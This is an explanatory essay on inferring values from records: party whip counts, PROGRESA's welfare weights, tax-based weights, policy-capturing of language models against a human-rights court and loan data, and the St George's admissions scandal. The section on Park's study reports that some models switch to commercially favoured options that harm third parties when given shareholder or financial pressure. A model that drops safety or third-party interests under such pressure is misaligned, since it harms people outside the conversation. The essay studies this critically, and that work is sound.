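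Canen and colleagues estimate that out of every 100 issues the majority party could take up, it never pursues 7 and drops another 2 after a whip count. The dropped bills appear in the archives, but the researchers had to infer the other 7 by assuming that existing policies follow a normal distribution. When they used only votes where the sponsor's party matched the model's prediction, the estimated share of issues that Democrats never pursued rose from 5–11 percent to 14–25 percent. Both figures leave out proposals that neither party meant to pursue. The estimates of party discipline do not depend on the assumption of a normal distribution.

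Changes in the agenda can also look like changes in members' values. The political scientist Frances Lee attributed more than a third of the growth in Senate polarization from 1981 to 2004 to changes in what senators voted on. Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder avoided this problem in *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress* (2024) by using a survey that asked House candidates a consistent set of questions from 1996 to 2008. They found that members' positions stayed stable in office, and that virtually all the growth in polarization came from more extreme members, mostly Republicans, replacing moderates.

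In NOMINATE scores, by contrast, about half of the growth comes from sitting members changing how they vote. If members' votes moved apart while their survey answers did not, stronger party discipline or a more divisive agenda could explain the difference. However, candidates answered the survey in public while seeking election, so it is not a record of their private views, and only about 28 percent of the members who served in the period answered at least twice. The survey result is compatible with the estimate of 65 percent for 2018, because that estimate concerns the size of the gap in voting, not the growth of the gap in stated positions.

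### Loyalty as one of a member's values

Ruth may follow her leaders because she believes in party loyalty. She might think that people voted for her party's programme and its members should deliver it, even when she would have preferred a smaller budget. Whip counts cannot distinguish this belief from fear of losing a committee seat, because either could lead her to say no at the count and then vote yes. Meisels and colleagues leave open whether ideal points represent deeply held ideology, strategic positions or partisan strength.

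An assistant helping Ruth draft her own housing budget should start from $28 billion, while one forecasting her next vote should use $33 billion. To advise her on whether to defy the whips, an assistant would also need to know why she usually gives in. Her votes after she announced her retirement would be useful evidence, because leaders would have less to offer her or threaten her with. If she still voted as if she wanted $33 billion, loyalty would be a more likely explanation than fear.

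## Mexico's PROGRESA anti-poverty programme

In 1997 the Mexican government launched PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if their children attended school and the family saw a doctor regularly. Administrators determined eligibility by ranking the households in each poor community on a poverty score, which drew on income, housing, language and other characteristics. Community meetings then reviewed the list, which changed the result for a small number of households. The ranking is a group's record, but unlike a roll-call vote, it doesn't show what each member of the group wanted.

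PROGRESA ranked Indigenous households well above otherwise similar households. The designers may have cared more about them, or the money may have done them more good. Economists use welfare weights to describe how much a gain to one person counts relative to the same gain to another. To infer these weights from a ranking, an observer needs to know how much each household would gain. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) estimates these gains from a randomised trial of PROGRESA.

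### From a ranking to welfare weights

In their model, the value of paying household $i$ is

$$\Delta S_i = w_i\left(\sum_j b_j\,\Delta v_{ij} + a\right).$$

Here $w_i$ is the household's welfare weight, $\Delta v_{ij}$ is the payment's effect on outcome $j$, such as consumption or sick days, and $b_j$ is the value of that outcome. The base value $a$ is the value of paying a household regardless of the payment's effect on the measured outcomes. Households with a higher $\Delta S_i$ rank higher, apart from random errors.

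Suppose a payment is worth 30 to a household in group A and 10 to one in group B, and the base value is zero. If A ranks first, then $30w_A > 10w_B$, so A's weight is more than one third of B's. The planner could still favour A, treat the groups equally or favour B. Ranking B first would reveal much more about the planner's values, because B's weight would have to be more than three times A's.

This calculation depends on the base value $a$. If $a$ is 10, ranking A first means $40w_A > 20w_B$, so A's weight must be more than half of B's. With a very large base value, differences in gains hardly matter and the ranking mostly follows the weights.

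More comparisons narrow the range. Suppose the base value is zero again, and another household in group A would gain only 12 and ranks below the household in group B. Then $12w_A < 10w_B$, so group A's weight must be between 0.33 and 0.83 times group B's. This works only if both households in group A have the same weight, although they gain different amounts.

### Estimating gains, then weights

Björkegren and colleagues first estimated how much households gained from the programme. The trial covered 506 villages, of which 320, chosen at random, joined in 1998. The other 186 did not join until 2000, so comparing the two groups shows the payments' effects. On average, the payments raised consumption by 0.149 on a log scale (standard error 0.015), or about 16 percent, and reduced sick days by 0.165 per young child (0.051). They had almost no effect on missed school days. The researchers then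 used regression to predict each household's gains from its characteristics. Indigenous households had larger gains in consumption.

The second step was to find the weights that best explained the ranking of 7,767 households with both a young child and a school-age child. The model treats the ranking as a series of choices of the next household from those that remain. The probability of picking household $i$ is proportional to $\exp(\Delta S_i)$. When only two households remain, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the value of paying each household in place of its score.

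A planner who favours certain households regardless of how much they gain could produce the same ranking as one who responds to gains. To tell the two apart, the researchers needed an exclusion restriction, meaning at least one characteristic that affects how much a household gains but not how much weight the planner gives it. They used details of the household's age and sex composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, arguing that the designers were unlikely to value a child's wellbeing differently because of who else lived in the house.

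This assumption is questionable because household structure was part of the poverty score. Having more young women in a household might have raised its score because it predicted poverty, while also predicting a larger rise in consumption. The method could then make a rule for finding poor households look like a preference for raising consumption.

### Indigenous households and other groups

The table compares households' priority in the ranking with their implied welfare weights and with the preferences of Mexican residents whom Björkegren and colleagues surveyed in 2023. All figures are logarithms, so zero means no difference. Brackets show 95 percent intervals.

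| Characteristic | Priority in the ranking | Implied welfare weight | Residents' stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 (0.581 to 0.634) | −0.174 (−0.225 to −0.042) | 0.065 (0.057 to 0.072) |
| Income (log) | −0.237 (−0.252 to −0.223) | −0.190 (−0.234 to −0.138) | −0.071 (−0.270 to 0.129) |
| Each household member | 0.116 (0.112 to 0.119) | 0.104 (0.082 to 0.118) | 0.015 (−0.018 to 0.048) |
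| Each year of the head's age | −0.020 (−0.021 to −0.018) | −0.016 (−0.021 to −0.010) | 0.004 (0.002 to 0.005) |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 (−1.263 to −0.850) | −0.727 (−0.944 to −0.502) | −0.065 (−0.099 to −0.030) |

Indigenous households had higher priority, but their implied weight was about 16 percent lower than that of similar non-Indigenous households. With equal weights, their larger gains would have raised their priority from 0.606 to 1.987. The other differences in priority mostly remain after allowing for gains. Doubling a household's income lowers its weight by about 12 percent, and each additional member raises it by about 11 percent. A household whose head finished middle school has roughly half the weight of one whose head did not.

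The result for indigenous households depends on how the researchers measured gains. They used the logarithm of consumption, so a rise from 100 to 110 pesos counts as much as one from 200 to 220. When they counted every peso equally, the implied weight for indigenous households became positive. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), an earlier version of the study, explains that if an analyst wrongly assumes each extra peso does the same amount of good, the welfare weights will include part of that error. The programme may then seem to value poor households' welfare more, when an extra peso may simply do those households more good.

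The weight on indigenous households also became positive when the researchers used only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking. In both versions it was still smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would suggest. So there is fairly strong evidence that the ranking exaggerates any favour towards indigenous households, but only weak evidence that they counted for less than others.

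### Whether planners and parents want the same things

The method can also test for paternalism, which here means valuing outcomes differently than the households do. A household that spends its money as it thinks best gets equal value from its last peso of food and its last peso of savings. A planner who shared the household's values wouldn't care whether it put an extra peso toward food or savings. The base value would capture how much the planner values the extra money, and the weight on consumption would be zero.

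The estimated weight on log consumption was 6.07 (4.04 to 7.19), relative to a base value of 1, and the researchers strongly rejected non-paternalism. The weight on missed school days was −0.48 (−1.33 to −0.03), which suggests the planner minded them slightly more than parents did. The weight on sick days was −0.05 (−0.52 to 0.56), too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

The weight on consumption has another possible explanation. Suppose the administrators favoured needy households for reasons that the data don't record, and those households spent more of their transfers on food. The method could then find a preference for raising consumption when the administrators only wanted to reach people in need. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

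The designers may have cared more about health and schooling than the small weights on them suggest. Official documents emphasised both, and families had to meet conditions on both to get the money. The analysis covers who received payments but leaves out those conditions, through which the designers may have expressed much of their concern for children.

### The 2023 survey

The researchers asked 429 residents to make hypothetical choices about which households should get help and which outcomes mattered most. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), the researchers' summary on VoxDev, describes residents' values as broadly similar to those implied by PROGRESA, except that residents favoured indigenous households.

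The similarity is loose. Residents' intervals for income and household size include zero. Residents gave slightly more weight to households with older heads, whereas the ranking implied less weight. Like the implied planner, they gave less weight to households with educated heads and did not want to leave everything to parents, but they were more concerned about children's health than the ranking implied. They also answered more than two decades after the programme began, so their answers are poor evidence of what Mexicans wanted in the 1990s.

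An allocation based on residents' preferences would have given indigenous households much higher priority (2.289 instead of 0.606). Yet average results would barely have changed. Missed school days would have fallen from 0.169 to 0.162 per child per month, and sick days from 0.645 to 0.634. A large disagreement about whom to help can therefore have little effect on a programme's average results.

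The government changed the poverty score in 2003. The new score implied a weight of 0.062 (0.005 to 0.196) for indigenous households, almost exactly the weight that residents, twenty years later, said they wanted. The new weight could reflect a change in values, but it could also be an accidental result of revising the formula for predicting poverty.

### Weights that nobody held

The designers drew up the original score before the trial had measured who would gain. If they expected indigenous households to gain no more than others, they deliberately favoured those households by ranking them higher, even though the method finds no favouritism when it uses the actual gains. As with the Federal Reserve's doves, mistaken beliefs can look like values. Björkegren and colleagues suggest showing policymakers the implied weights so that they can change the policy if the weights surprise them.

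The designers may not have weighed gains. They first classified households as poor or not poor by income per person, then built a score that predicted this classification from other characteristics. Someone who only wanted to identify poor households could have produced the negative weight for indigenous households without any view about indigenous people.

Some set of welfare weights can justify almost any allocation. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove this for the decisions of machine-learning classifiers, such as who gets a loan. The existing allocation is optimal if each person $i$ has the weight $w_i = k/m_i$, where $m_i$ is what that person would gain from a little more of the good and $k$ is the same for everyone. A person who would gain 30 gets one third of the weight of a person who would gain 10. The proof doesn't depend on how the allocation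 was chosen, so similar weights would exist even if it came from a lottery.

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) proposes asking which welfare function a prediction policy optimises. Hu and Chen's result implies that such a function usually exists, even when the developers never thought about welfare. The PROGRESA analysis is more restrictive because it lets weights depend on only five characteristics. A lottery would fit such a model badly, so the observer would at least have some warning.

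### Taxes and political parties

Economists have long inferred welfare weights from taxes. They take an existing tax schedule and find the weights that would make it the best one available. Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, applied this inverse-optimum method to all US income tax returns for 2012.

A tax cut worth $1 to people with high incomes cost the government only about 65 cents, because lower rates lead them to earn more and they pay tax on the extra income. Giving $1 more to low earners through a tax credit cost about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to get a larger credit. A planner who considers the tax schedule optimal must think that the last dollar of public money does equal good whether it goes to the rich or the poor. That dollar buys $1.54 of benefit for the rich or 87 cents for the poor, so the planner must value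 a dollar of benefit to the poor about 1.77 times as much as a dollar of benefit to the rich.

Hendren mainly uses these weights to measure what it costs to move money between rich and poor. The weights describe a planner's values only if the planner chose the schedule with those costs in mind and was free to choose another.

Political parties often lack this freedom. Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, studied the detailed tax plans that four parties submitted to the Netherlands' official economic forecasting bureau before the 2002 election. Every party, including the socialists, implicitly gave more weight to people with middle incomes than to the poor, and almost none to the rich. The parties' weights also differed little from those implied by the existing tax system.

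Dutch socialists probably appeared to favour the middle class over the poor because middle-income voters decide elections and large tax reforms are difficult, not because the socialists cared less about the poor. Jacobs and colleagues call their estimates political weights because the estimates also reflect the parties' efforts to win votes and enter government.

### Learning how much a policymaker dislikes inequality

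A planner who gives everyone the same weight may still prefer an equal distribution. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study how to infer this preference from a policymaker's past choices. They assume that the policymaker ranks outcomes by a power mean. For $d$ people with equal weights and utilities $u_1, \dots, u_d$, which measure how well off each person is, the power mean is

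$$M_p(u) = \left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

A lower exponent $p$ means a stronger dislike of inequality. Suppose a policymaker can give two people utilities of 4 each, or give one of them 1 and the other 9.

| Exponent | Value of (4, 4) | Value of (1, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$, the average | 4 | 5 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 4 | 4 |
| $p = 0$, the geometric mean | 4 | 3 |
| $p = -\infty$, the lowest utility | 4 | 1 |

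A policymaker who chooses (4, 4) over (1, 9) must have an exponent below 0.5. If the same policymaker would choose (1, 9) over (3.5, 3.5), the exponent must also be above about 0.26. Each further choice can narrow the range.

This reasoning assumes that both people count equally. A policymaker with $p = 1$, who does not mind inequality, would also choose (4, 4) if they gave the first person more than 62.5 percent of the total weight. One choice therefore cannot show whether the policymaker wants equality or favours the person who would otherwise get 1.

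Pardeshi and colleagues prove that a learner can handle both unknowns with enough comparisons. The number needed grows in proportion to $\log d$ if the weights are known and $d \log d$ if they are unknown. Going from 100 people to 10,000 doubles the number needed with known weights and multiplies it by 200 with unknown ones. If each recorded choice has a known probability $\rho$ of being wrong, the number is also multiplied by $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, which is 4 when a quarter of the choices are wrong and 25 when 40 percent are.

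These results guarantee good predictions of similar choices, but not that the learner will find the right exponent. In one set of simulations, the true exponent was −1.62 and the estimates varied widely. The researchers suspect that changing a negative exponent has little effect on predictions. A system could therefore imitate a policymaker well in familiar situations and still be wrong about how much inequality the policymaker would accept in a new one.

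The researchers tested their method on realistic utilities for 18 people involved in a US food-donation charity, including donors, volunteers and recipients. But they simulated the choices using exponents and weights they had picked, so the tests don't show whether real policymakers follow a power mean. The method also assumes everyone's utilities are known. PROGRESA needed a large trial to estimate gains, and simpler data may not be enough. Halpern and colleagues point out that asking people only which of two options they prefer can give too little information about the size of their gains to support an egalitarian welfare function.

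The scale for utility also matters. If an analyst replaced each utility with its square root, (4, 4) would become (2, 2) and (1, 9) would become (1, 3). A policymaker indifferent between the original outcomes would then seem to care only about the total. Analysts of PROGRESA face the same problem when choosing between pesos and log consumption.

### Asking the public directly

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, surveyed 2,068 people in the UK instead of inferring values from policy. They asked how valuable it would be to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels on a 0–10 scale. If a rise from 2 to 3 was worth 100, the median answer for a rise from 9 to 10 was 49. The answers correspond to an exponent of about 0.52, so a planner who followed them would be almost indifferent between satisfaction levels of (4, 4)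 and (1, 9) for two people.

Many people found the task difficult, and 21 percent said the questions made no sense to them. This group showed no dislike of inequality, while those who found the questions completely clear had an implied exponent of about 0.39. The results can also depend on which question is asked. Layard and Oparina compare their survey with one that asked 300 people to choose between gambles over life satisfaction. In that survey, a rise from 8 to 10 was worth only about 2 to 13 percent as much as a rise from 2 to 4, compared with over 50 percent in their own.

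A single exponent may also be too simple, because a power mean's aversion to inequality doesn't change with the overall level of welfare. If it ranks (4, 4) above (1, 9), it must also rank (40, 40) above (10, 90). *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), which applies its theory to the allocation of ventilators, proposes welfare functions that give more priority to the worst-off when overall welfare is low. If a health agency had such values, an exponent learned from its decisions in an emergency would overstate its aversion to inequality in normal times.

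## Language models matched to the past decisions of a court and a bank

When a court or a lender has decided thousands of similar cases, researchers can use the record to estimate how much each fact counted. An organization that wants a language model to decide new cases in its place could use those estimates to check whether the model weighs the facts the same way. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tried this with 1,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 1,000 loans from a German bank. Their estimates for the court capture part of how it decides. However, they mistook the borrowers' repayment history for the bank's decisions, so their estimates for the bank do not describe its decision-making.

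### Comparing two sets of weights

Psychologists call the method policy capturing. It comes from Egon Brunswik's lens model, which represents a judgment $J$ as a weighted sum of observable facts, or cues:

$$J = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i C_i.$$

Here $C_i$ is the value of cue $i$ and $\beta_i$ is its weight. Given enough decisions, a regression finds the weights that best predict them. Weller and Barkett cite a study of depression treatment that compared the weights implied by clinical guidelines with those implied by individual doctors' prescriptions. Their own study replaces the guidelines with an organization's past decisions and the doctor with a language model.

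They fitted one set of weights to the organization's decisions and another to each model's decisions on the same kind of cases. Then they compared the two sets by cosine similarity. If the organization gives cue $i$ a weight of $a_i$ and the model gives it a weight of $b_i$, the similarity is

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

Suppose there are only two cues, a long delay and a missing lawyer, and the court weights them 3 and 1. A model with weights of 6 and 2 scores 1, because only the proportions matter. A model with weights of 1 and 3 scores 0.6, one with −1 and 3 scores 0, and one with −3 and −1 scores −1.

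Comparing weights as well as outcomes matters because two decision-makers can agree for a long time while relying on different factors. If most applicants who suffered a long delay also had no lawyer, a model that based its decisions only on whether applicants had a lawyer would agree with a court that considered only delay, until a case had one of these defects but not the other.

### Ten models and the right to a fair trial

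All the court cases concerned Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. Each case had 45 yes-or-no cues in nine groups, including delay, access to a lawyer and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten language models received a structured profile of each case and decided whether there had been a violation.

Without further guidance, the models' similarity to the court ranged from −0.211 to 0.844. Price and general benchmark scores did not predict which models were most similar. Grok 4.1 Fast's similarity was 0.842, for example, while Mistral Large's was 0.083 and DeepSeek-v3.2's was 0.062.

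Weller and Barkett then told the models how the court weighed the cues, describing those with high weights as strong indicators and the rest as moderate or weak. Eight of the ten models moved closer to the court. The table gives results for five models, and the gains of the last three were statistically significant.

| Model | Similarity without guidance | Similarity when told the court's weights |
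|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.824 | 0.869 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.592 | 0.768 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.057 | 0.625 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.211 | 0.695 |

Asking models to correct themselves worked less reliably. When the researchers showed each model how its own weights differed from the court's, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.755, but Grok 4.1 Fast lost 0.346.

These gains show that some models can follow a list of weights. They are weaker evidence that a model has adopted the court's way of reasoning, because the instructions and the standard for judging the result came from the same regression. Models more similar to the court also predicted its decisions more accurately (a correlation of 0.85 across models and conditions), but the method nearly guarantees this. The regression picks the weights that best predict the court's decisions, so a model with similar weights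 should predict them well too.

### How much of the court's reasoning the weights capture

The court's weights themselves predict its decisions only moderately well. Weller and Barkett report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.714 for the court regression. This is the probability that the regression gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the court found a violation than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. The regression therefore puts almost three in ten such pairs in the wrong order. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

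A language model could therefore match the court's estimated weights exactly and still miss much of what decided the cases. What it misses may include facts outside the 45 cues and combinations that a weighted sum can't express, such as a rule that delay counts only if the applicant did not cause it. Weller and Barkett acknowledge both limits. Chance also affects the weights, since 1,000 cases are not many for 45 cues. One way to gauge this would be to fit weights to two separate halves of the court's cases and compare them. If their similarity were only 0.85, the best models' weights would already be as close to the court's as the two halves' weights are to each other.

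GPT-5.4-mini, which got the highest score, had also coded the cues from the case descriptions, using a codebook based on the court's case law. If it tended to mark a delay as serious because the case looked like a violation, the cues would already contain its own judgment of the outcome. Grok 4.1 Fast scored almost as high without having coded anything, so any advantage from coding the cues was probably small. Having people code a sample of the cases would show whether the model's coding was biased in this way.

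The case descriptions are a bigger worry because the court writes them in the same document that announces the outcome. They come from a collection that Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues released in 2021, which takes the facts from the court's published judgments. Whoever drafts a judgment may emphasize the facts that support the ruling and say little about the others, so the weights may partly describe how the court justifies its decisions. An AI system handling new applications would have to work from the competing accounts of an applicant and a government, before anyone had decided which facts mattered.

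### Verdicts without shared reasons

The court's judges mostly sit in panels and decide by majority, so a set of weights could predict every verdict without matching any judge's own weights. Suppose one judge cares only about delay, another only about access to a lawyer, and a third only about bias in the tribunal. Each votes for a violation whenever that defect is present, so the panel finds a violation whenever a case has at least two of the three. A regression on the verdicts would give the defects equal weights. A language model that also weighed them equally would have a similarity of 1 to the panel and 0.58 to each judge.

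Legal scholars call a related problem the doctrinal paradox. For example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breached? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
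| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge applies the law correctly. If they vote on the outcome, the defendant wins by 2 to 1. If they vote on each issue and apply the law to the results, the defendant loses. An observer who saw only the verdict "not liable" would conclude that the court had found no valid contract or no breach, but a majority of the judges would reject either explanation.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a procedure for turning members' judgments on connected questions into group judgments works whatever consistent opinions the members hold, counts all members equally and applies the same standard to every proposition. For some combinations of opinions, it will leave a question unanswered or give the group contradictory answers.

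The example of the three judges shows why. Two of them accept that the contract was valid, two that the defendant breached it, and two that the defendant is not liable. A procedure that treats all judges and all propositions alike must accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting them contradicts the law, and so does rejecting them, because the defendant would then be liable without a valid contract or a breach.

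A court that votes on each issue separately can reach an outcome that most of its judges oppose. Voting only on outcomes avoids this, but may leave the court with no set of reasons that a majority shares. Someone who wants to learn a court's reasons from its verdicts therefore needs to know how it votes, and preferably what each judge thought about each issue. Judges of the European Court of Human Rights can publish separate opinions, which provide some evidence of what they thought, though judges elsewhere have voted with a majority they privately disagreed with. List and Pettit went on to argue that some groups are agents in their own right, but a regression on verdicts cannot establish that.

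### Loans that the bank had already granted

For the bank, Weller and Barkett used the German Credit data, which give 20 facts about each of 1,000 people and label 70 percent of them good risks and 30 percent bad. They compared five models on 600 cases, half good and half bad. Similarity ranged from −0.25 to 0.06 without guidance and never exceeded 0.21, even when the researchers told the models the weights. Without guidance, the models agreed with the labels in 44 to 54 percent of cases, about the rate expected by chance, while a regression on the 20 facts agreed with them in 71.5 percent.

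A regression could predict each model's answers from the same facts with an AUC above 0.9, so the models were not deciding at random. But they followed very different policies. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5 percent of the applicants good, while GPT-5.4-mini rated 68 percent good. When the researchers told Grok 4.1 Fast that it approved too few people, its approval rate rose from 37.5 percent to 99.5 percent.

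The labels record whether borrowers repaid their loans, but Weller and Barkett describe them as the bank's decisions and suggest that credit officers may have weighed some facts in discriminatory ways. Universität Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, which reproduces the description from a data archive in Munich, defines the label as 1 if the borrower repaid the loan and 0 if the borrower did not repay it properly. All 1,000 people were former borrowers. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey that lists these data among the three most used in research on algorithmic fairness, also says that everyone in the sample had received a loan. Weller and Barkett do not address the fact that the bank had already approved everyone in the data. They also place the decisions in the 1990s, whereas R Documentation's *German credit scoring data* dates the loans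 to 1973–1975.

The bank approved everyone in the file, so its decisions can't be used to infer what it was looking for. The regression weights show which of these borrowers later had trouble repaying. To work out the bank's policy, a researcher would also need the applications it rejected.

The low similarity therefore shows that the models were bad at predicting which West German borrowers of the 1970s would default. It isn't evidence that they failed or refused to adopt a bank's values.

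### Sex and foreign workers in the loan data

In the credit study, Weller and Barkett calculated each fact's share of the total weight, including facts that anti-discrimination law now protects. In the regression on the labels, marital status and sex together had a share of 0.16 and being a foreign worker had 0.13, about as much as housing (0.16) or time in a job (0.17). The models' average shares started at 0.08 for marital status and sex and 0.11 for being a foreign worker.

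When the researchers told the models the weights, the average share of the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and that of the loan's duration from 0.06 to 0.18. The share of foreign-worker status fell in four models, from 0.15 to 0.03 in Claude Haiku 4.5, and stayed the same in the fifth. The share of marital status and sex barely changed. Weller and Barkett read this as models adopting the legitimate part of a policy and resisting the rest. They concede that the models may be unable to adopt an arbitrary policy, and that the task may be too hard.

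Arithmetic could also explain some of the fall in the protected facts' shares. The shares add up to a fixed total, so when the checking account's share rises, the other facts' combined share must fall. If unprotected facts with similar starting shares fell just as much, there would be no sign of special resistance to the protected ones. What the models wrote about their decisions doesn't establish whether there was such resistance, because Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8 percent of cases.

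The labels also don't support the idea that the bank's decisions were biased against foreign workers. Going by Universität Hamburg's percentages, 4 of the 300 bad loans and 33 of the 700 good ones went to foreign workers. About 11 percent of the foreign workers in the file therefore failed to repay properly, compared with 31 percent of everyone else. A regression on these labels would count being a foreign worker in an applicant's favour. But a prejudiced bank could have produced the same pattern by lending only to the safest foreign workers, and four bad loans are too few to tell whether this one did.

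Some of the documentation is also wrong. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, the popular 1994 release, which Weller and Barkett cite, reverses the code for foreign workers, so fewer than 5 percent of the borrowers appear to be German. The survey notes that this doesn't affect calculations that use only the numbers. It could greatly affect a language model, which works from the words. If the case profiles followed the 1994 documentation, the models read that nearly every applicant was a foreign worker, and the real foreign workers' better repayment record appeared to belong to Germans. An observer could then easily mistake the weight on foreign-worker status for prejudice against foreigners.

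The weight on sex has no clear meaning either. Single men share a code with women who were married, separated or divorced, so a researcher cannot recover the borrowers' sex from the data.

One detail in the file may reflect what the bank's staff believed. According to the Munich description, experienced loan officers used their judgment to set the points for each category. Shorter loans and larger savings get more points. Foreign workers get 1 point and everyone else gets 2. If more points mean lower risk here too, the officers considered foreign workers a worse risk, although those in the file repaid more often. But with only two categories, the numbers may just be labels.

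### Admissions at St George's

St George's Hospital Medical School in London had a record of actual decisions. In the 1970s a member of staff, Geoffrey Franglen, wrote a program to choose which applicants the school would interview, hoping to save work and make the choices more consistent. According to a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *A Blot on the Profession*, he studied the staff's choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a correlation of 90 to 95 percent with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

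The program gave women and people from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview than other equally qualified applicants. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. After two lecturers, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, reported the program in 1986, the Commission for Racial Equality investigated and found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race.

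The program was a success if judged by how well it matched the school's past decisions. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that when an internal review questioned the rules on names and birthplaces, Franglen answered that they came from data on earlier admissions. His answer gave a reason to believe that the rules described the school's practice accurately, but it didn't justify continuing to use them. Similarly, Weller and Barkett would use their method to bring a model closer to an organization only where the organization's policy is legitimate, and otherwise to find out what the policy is.

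A program that faithfully copies a panel's gradings may not match any member of the panel. Suppose half of the assessors took 10 points off applicants with foreign names and half took off none. A program fitted to all the gradings would turn the prejudice of half the assessors into a consistent deduction of about 5 points for every such applicant. An applicant with a foreign name who was 3 points above the cutoff before any deduction would have an even chance with the panel, depending on who read the form, and no chance with the program.

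Other parts of the school's record were misleading. About 12 percent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School, so comparing student numbers would have made St George's look unusually fair. The lack of complaints didn't mean that the staff approved, since many of them, according to the editorial, had no idea what the program contained. Those who did know had reason to keep quiet. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls that most of his colleagues ostracised him after he spoke up, and that he was told he had lost any chance of becoming a professor.

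### What a vendor's training allows

An organization that knows exactly how it wants cases decided may be unable to get a commercial model to decide them that way. Companies that sell language models train them to be safe, honest and harmless, and their customers can't undo that training. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that this limits which recommendations an organization can get from a model, however it words its requests.

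Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and one that served the company's commercial aims. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or halt production to find the source. Each model answered 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures: a duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and strong competition. A reversal means a model favoured the cautious option under neutral wording and the commercial one under pressure. The table covers only the dilemmas in which the model favoured caution under neutral wording.

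| Model | Cautious answers, neutral wording | Cautious answers under pressure | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 58% | 43% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 92% | 82% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 74% | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 1.7% |

Comparing the two versions of Llama isolates the effect of the training, which cut reversals from 66.7 to 8.8 percent. But pressure lowered the share of cautious answers by similar amounts, about 15 points before the training and 10 points after it. Training mostly raised the share of cautious answers the model gave without pressure. A model that starts at 58 percent falls below half after a drop of just over 8 points, compared with just over 42 points for one that starts at 92 percent.

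Park's own formula makes the same point. If a model gives the cautious answer with probability $p_0$, the smallest change in its behaviour that would bring it to an even split, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4p_0(1-p_0)}.$$

This is 0.51 when $p_0$ is 0.9 and 1.61 when it is 0.99.

Park's conclusion that better prompting cannot solve the problem goes further than the evidence. The pressures were deliberately short and generic, and none gave the model a company's actual policy. In the court study, describing the court's weights raised GPT-5.4-nano from −0.211 to 0.695. The limits also depend on the subject and the vendor. Neither commercial model reversed on physical safety or honesty, but in dilemmas about harm to third parties, GPT-5-mini reversed in 78 percent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5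 in 11 percent. Park also leaves aside the case of an organization that trains an open model itself and can therefore change the defaults.

Alignment training also changed whose interests came first. Park asked both versions of Llama to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions. Shareholders came first in 69 percent of rankings before training and 28 percent after, while customers rose from 8 to 42 percent. The rankings were about equally lopsided in both versions, so a company can't get neutral advice just by choosing a model without alignment training.

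Limits of this kind would be good if they stopped a school from marking down applicants for their surnames, but they are harder to justify when a hospital or a firm has a lawful policy that its vendor's model will not apply. They also affect what anyone can later learn from the organization's decisions. If managers follow a model's advice for several years, their decisions will partly reflect the vendor's priorities, and a system trained on that record would attribute those priorities to the organization.

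## Message archives of closed companies

When a startup closes, its founders can sell its staff's emails, chat messages and task tickets. AI developers buy these archives to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise office work. The data on the court and the German bank contained only facts and outcomes, but a company's messages can also show who argued for what before a decision. But nearly everyone who wrote the messages was doing a job, often with targets someone else had set.

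### Sellers and prices

The best-documented seller is SimpleClosure, a firm that handles payroll, taxes and investor settlements for startups that are shutting down. In April 2026 it opened Asset Hub, a marketplace where founders can sell source code and workspace data. SimpleClosure's *Turn your startup assets into capital* uses "workspace data" to mean communications, documents, designs and tickets from tools such as Slack, email and Notion.

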